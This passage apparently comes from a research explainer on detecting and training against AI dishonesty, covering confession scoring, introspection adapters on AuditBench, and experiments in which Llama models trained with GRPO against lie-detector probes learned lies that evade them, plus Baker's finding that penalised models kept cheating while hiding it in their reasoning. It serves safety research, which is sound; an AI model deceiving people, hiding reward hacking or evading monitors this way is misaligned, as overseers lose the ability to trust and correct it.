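Developers can try to train a model to make the admissions it leaves out. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposes fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning so that it acknowledges when a cue in the prompt has influenced it, such as a professor's opinion that points to a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning then has some admissions to reinforce.

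A developer could also ask for a confession after each answer and score it separately. Suppose an answer that fools the grader earns one point and an accurate confession earns another. The model can earn both points by cheating and then admitting it, so it has no reason to hide the cheating. If it lost the first point by confessing, it could score higher by hiding the cheating. The scheme still needs a grader who can tell whether a confession is accurate. A grader who believes the arthritis myth would reward a model for confessing to an error when it had told the truth.

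Shenoy and colleagues worked on a much larger scale to train models to describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single "introspection adapter", a small set of extra parameters that makes any of these copies describe its behaviour when asked. They also used DPO to train the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones. They hope it will also work on a copy whose behaviour nobody knows.

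On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to confess.

The adapter's results on the replica from the hidden-objectives game are more revealing. With the adapter, the model's answers to 100 questions disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, including one that its training had not directly taught. Without the adapter, they disclosed 2. No answer stated that the model was trying to score well with reward models, so an auditor would have had to infer that objective from the disclosed behaviours.

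The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to report behaviours from its own training examples in models that have none of them. For the UK institute's sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't sandbag. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags should raise that to only about 19% after one such answer. Many answers together would be stronger evidence, provided that the auditor knows how often the adapter reports sandbagging in similar models that don't sandbag.

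### Planted and unplanned objectives

Researchers plant objectives so that they know the right answer and can count the failures, which makes the negative results useful. The loan experiment is one clear example, which is enough to show that written reasoning can omit the rule that decides every case.

Successes in finding planted behaviours carry over less well to objectives learned in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. An agent that could read these changes was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents limited to simple prompting. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data seemed to remove most of this signal. An objective that emerged gradually from long and varied reward training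 might also leave a much weaker signal.

Hidden behaviours also seem harder for a model to report if it had them before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without teaching the adapter to report it. The model described that behaviour in 8 to 10% of its answers, compared with 22 to 26% when the researchers added the same behaviour after training the adapter.

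An unplanned objective may not have a neat description either. In AuditBench, a guess is right if it matches a sentence the researchers wrote in advance. A model that has learned to please its graders may have a loose collection of habits, some general and some limited to one subject, and two competent auditors could describe them differently. The loan experiment is closer to this situation than the synthetic documents are, because the researchers chose the reward but not how the model would satisfy it. For a similar test of truthfulness, researchers could train a model with a grader whose mistakes they know, then ask auditors who don't know about those mistakes to work out what the model learned.

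Until such tests exist, a clean audit should change an auditor's mind only moderately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects hidden objectives 58% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 10%. If it detects them only 22% of the time, the success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 16%.

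## What happens when a lie detector or truth probe becomes part of training?

An audit may reveal that a model misleads people, but its developers still have to train it to stop, and human raters often can't check the answers that matter. No rater can look up the village schoolteacher, for example. If a probe could detect from the model's activations that "1847" was a guess, developers could lower the reward for that answer, and reward training would have feedback on questions that people can't grade.

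If the reward depends on a probe's score, the model can improve that score without becoming honest. It might learn to word its false claims so that the probe misses them. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model might also learn to represent the same claims differently. The developers would then have a dishonest model and a probe that no longer reliably detected its lies.

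*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a forum review, sets out the dispute over whether to take this risk. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought".) Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Baker and colleagues later observed something similar. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating on programming tasks, it kept cheating but stopped making this obvious in its reasoning. On the other side, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that all alignment training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's outputs but never on its internals, and thinks the answer depends on facts not yet established.

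### Lies that pay unless a detector catches them

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this directly. They used language models to generate about 65,000 examples, each with a prompt containing some facts, a question about them, and a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one example, an entertainment app's assistant learns from its prompt that a faulty filter led it to recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief then asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive reply denies it. As in the shop experiment, a reply counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

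The training had four steps:

1. Fit a probe to 5% of the examples, using correct labels and the activations of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Run the probe on the remaining replies. A truthful reply is worth 1 point, a lie that the probe misses 2, and a lie that it catches −1. These values stand for cheap raters who like the lies, and careful reviewers who check whatever the probe flags.
3. Simulate a labeller who chooses between the two replies in each pair, using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn points into probabilities.
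4. Train the model on these choices, either with DPO or by fitting a reward model and using GRPO.

By the formula, the labeller prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time. (The paper's text gives 5% for detected lies, which would fit a gap of three points instead of two.)

With GRPO, the outcome depended heavily on the probe's sensitivity, the share of lies it catches. When sensitivity was below roughly 70%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers, and the probe used for labelling missed nearly all of those lies. At 95% sensitivity, one model lied in only 8 of 100 sampled answers. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities.

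The original Llama lied in 22% of its answers, typically when the lie was trivial or the prompt said that outsiders were forcing the assistant to lie. The best GRPO model was therefore more honest than the model it started from. A DPO model trained with an 82% sensitive probe improved less, lying in 15% of its answers. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so differences of a few points may not be meaningful.

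### Why exploration and the reference model matter

Suppose a probe catches every lie with the same probability t, however the model words it. A lie then earns on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

The truth earns 1 point, so lying earns more on average only if the probe catches fewer than a third of lies. But one model trained using GRPO, with a probe that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, lied in 93% of its answers. At that detection rate, a lie would have earned only 0.29 points on average, so the model must have learned to tell lies that the probe was less likely to catch.

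GRPO makes this possible because the model tries out different answers. It wrote eight to each prompt, and if a lie's wording scored well, training made that wording more common in the next batch. DPO uses one fixed lie and one fixed truth per question, so the model learns roughly how often labellers prefer lies but little about which lies will get past the probe. With a probe that catches 82% of lies, the simulated labeller would prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs. The DPO model's 15% is much closer to this than to GRPO's extremes.

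In the GRPO runs, the reward model also had to learn which lies the probe would miss. A probe with 95% sensitivity misses only about 3,000 of 62,000 lies, so the reward model has few examples to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave used a more accurate reward model, trained on the points themselves, the trained model kept lying even at higher probe sensitivities. Larger models might also learn evasion from fewer examples, though probes work better on them too. Trials with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

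The KL penalty helped because the reference model was mostly honest. Suppose the reference model tells a lie that evades the probe once in a million answers and otherwise tells the truth, and the lie scores one point more. The earlier formula for the best policy gives the lie a probability of about 2% when β = 0.1, but 99.8% when β = 0.05. In the experiment, when the probe caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05. The answers also became formulaic as the penalty weakened, so a person reading many of them would probably have noticed something wrong. When the probe caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less. Developers can't rely on this protection if they train reasoning models with a weak KL penalty or none.

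An appendix to the paper compares the probe with random checks. With 80% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, careful reviewers must check 54,600 of 120,000 replies. If they checked the same number at random, a lie would earn about 0.64 points on average, still less than the truth, and its wording would not affect its chance of being checked. The probe has a clearer advantage when lies are rare, because random checks would then be spent mostly on honest answers.

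A preliminary test removed the careful reviewers and let the probe's verdict stand, so true answers that it wrongly flagged also lost points. The results were similar up to a sensitivity of about 90%, but lying seemed to increase again above that. A very sensitive probe raises more false alarms, and these may have given the reward model extra information about what the probe responds to.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

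Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, report a more encouraging result in *Features as Rewards* (2026). They used probes to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to maintain, retract or correct it. In one example, Gemma wrote that the young Grace Kelly staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor", then corrected itself and said there was no such estate.

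Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score how well the model handled the claim. This score is the main part of the reward, which also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic. During training, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text.

All the probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using Gemini as the grader for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The probes also beat Gemma's own ratings by nearly 15 percentage points at picking the best of 256 attempts to deal with a false claim. Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain information missing from its ratings, although the probes had the advantage of training on Gemini's labels.

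The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma without any probes. The reduction has three parts:

| What reduced the false claims | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer in the first place | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in the text prevented later ones | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims | 13% |

Reward training alone therefore reduces hallucinations by 10% when the model writes without the probes. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come from saying less. The untrained Gemma already had about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Training improved the full system considerably, but much of the 58% reduction comes from running probes while the model writes. The system also picks the best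 of 32 attempts at each correction, which adds slightly to the total.

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own account of the work, argues that the model didn't learn to evade the probes. The best evidence is that Gemini judged more of the corrections and retractions successful as training went on. If the model had only found wording that the probes scored highly, the scores should have risen without this improvement. After training, the corrections selected using the reward probes were also equally good whether the probes were run on the original model's activations or the trained model's, though the researchers checked this in only one run.

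The monitoring probes also still worked on the trained model. When the system inserted corrections in the text, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. This is weaker evidence against evasion, because training never rewarded the model for getting claims past these probes.

Gemini labelled the training data and graded the results, so a mistake the probes learned from Gemini could count as a success. The researchers audited many of the labels by hand, which reduces this concern. They also accept that a model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

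### A truth probe as a reward for yes/no answers

An earlier Cambridge dissertation, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), used a truth probe to score the answers themselves. It trained two versions of Vicuna 7B with PPO on QNLI, a dataset that asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The reward came from a probe on a different model, UnifiedQA. For each of Vicuna's answers, the probe read UnifiedQA's activations on a yes/no pair of prompts that asked whether the answer was truthful, similar to the pairs used for CCS.

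Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 81.2% for one version and from 69.0% to 87.0% for the other, after at most 8,192 training prompts. But the probe had learned from 10,000 labelled examples, and the dissertation doesn't compare this with training Vicuna on those labels directly. The answers also depend on a sentence in the prompt, so the improvement may reflect better reading or a better grasp of the task. Scores on TruthfulQA rose by only 1.6 and 1.5 points, which Macijauskas interprets as a broader gain in truthfulness but could be chance.

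We learn more about probes as rewards from the failures. Vicuna sometimes answered with something other than "Yes" or "No", and because the probe had never learned to judge such answers, it gave some of them very high scores. Vicuna then produced more of them. Macijauskas fixed this by giving every such answer −1 without using the probe. Even so, every run broke down numerically before finishing one pass through the training data. Probes fitted without labels didn't work as rewards at all. One such probe, related to CCS, had an AUROC of 0.54 on the QNLI questions, compared with 0.94 for the labelled probe.

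### Why did only one of these models learn to lie?

Goodfire gives much of the credit to the frozen copy. Because the reward probes read that copy's activations, the model in training couldn't improve its score by changing how it represented a claim. This removes one way of evading a probe, but it can't be the whole explanation. The detector in the DolusChat experiment (named after Cundy and Gleave's dataset) also read only the original model's activations, and training with GRPO still produced wording that got past it.

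More importantly, the experiments differed in what they rewarded. Cundy and Gleave's labellers valued an undetected lie above the truth, so a model could earn the most reward by lying and evading the probe. In the other two experiments, a false answer that fooled the probe earned no more than a true answer with the same score, though a model might still evade the probe if that were easier than being right.

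Ordinary RLHF can resemble the first arrangement. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred the false "1847" to an honest admission of uncertainty. If developers add a probe but keep those raters, the model gets the most reward by giving the false answer in a form the probe doesn't detect. The probe then has to be sensitive enough, or the KL penalty strong enough, to outweigh the raters' preference. It is safer to stop rewarding false answers that developers can identify.

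The experiments also dealt with different faults. Gemma's false claims mostly came from failures to recall or check facts, while the DolusChat model contradicted facts in its own prompt. A method's success at reducing the first kind of error is only weak evidence that it would remove deliberate deception.

### Keeping a detector out of training

Developers can also reserve a detector for testing. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) illustrates the advantage with invented numbers. Suppose only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a model trained without the test passes it, the model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers train the model to pass the test and passing is easy to fake, the chance may stay near 10%, because training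 mostly turns detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment.

In this example, developers can discard a model that fails and try another method without weakening the test, as long as the methods succeed or fail independently. They would need between five and six attempts on average to get a pass. A commenter objected that the methods' chances of success are probably correlated. In the extreme case where either all the methods work or none do, a pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment, but a failure followed by a pass brings it back to 10%. Developers who keep retraining until something passes should therefore count the failures as evidence too.

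The benefit also depends on the quality of the test. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that the method works to about 2%. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. Some are more useful in training and others as held-out tests, so developers have to decide which to hold out.

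A reserved detector should have different weaknesses from the one used in training. Suppose each of two probes catches 80% of a model's lies, and the model learns to evade the first completely. The second still catches 80% if the lies it misses are unrelated to those the first missed, but none if both miss the same lies. Two probes fitted to the same examples and the same layer may miss mostly the same lies. A behavioural test in which the prompt supplies the facts, as in DolusChat, might complement a probe better. Researchers could measure the overlap by training against one of the AuditBench tools and checking how much worse the others become at finding whatever misbehaviour remains.

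Even the detector used in training may still be somewhat useful. Most of the 93% deceptive model's lies scored below the probe's threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

Developers can also misread a probe when they retest it after training. As with the quirky models, a probe fitted only where the model should answer truthfully may follow either the truth or the answer the task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when the task calls for a lie on a yes/no question, these are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to one. An AUROC of 0.05 for truth could therefore mean that the probe follows the answer the task calls for, and wouldn't show that the model had lost track of the truth.

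Refitting the probe can make the results even harder to interpret. In one comparison, a refitted probe and a frozen one were both perfect on new examples of truthful answering, but on another set of test cases the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Developers who want to know whether training changed the model should therefore fit the reserved probe before training, keep it fixed, and include examples in which the true answer differs from the prescribed one.
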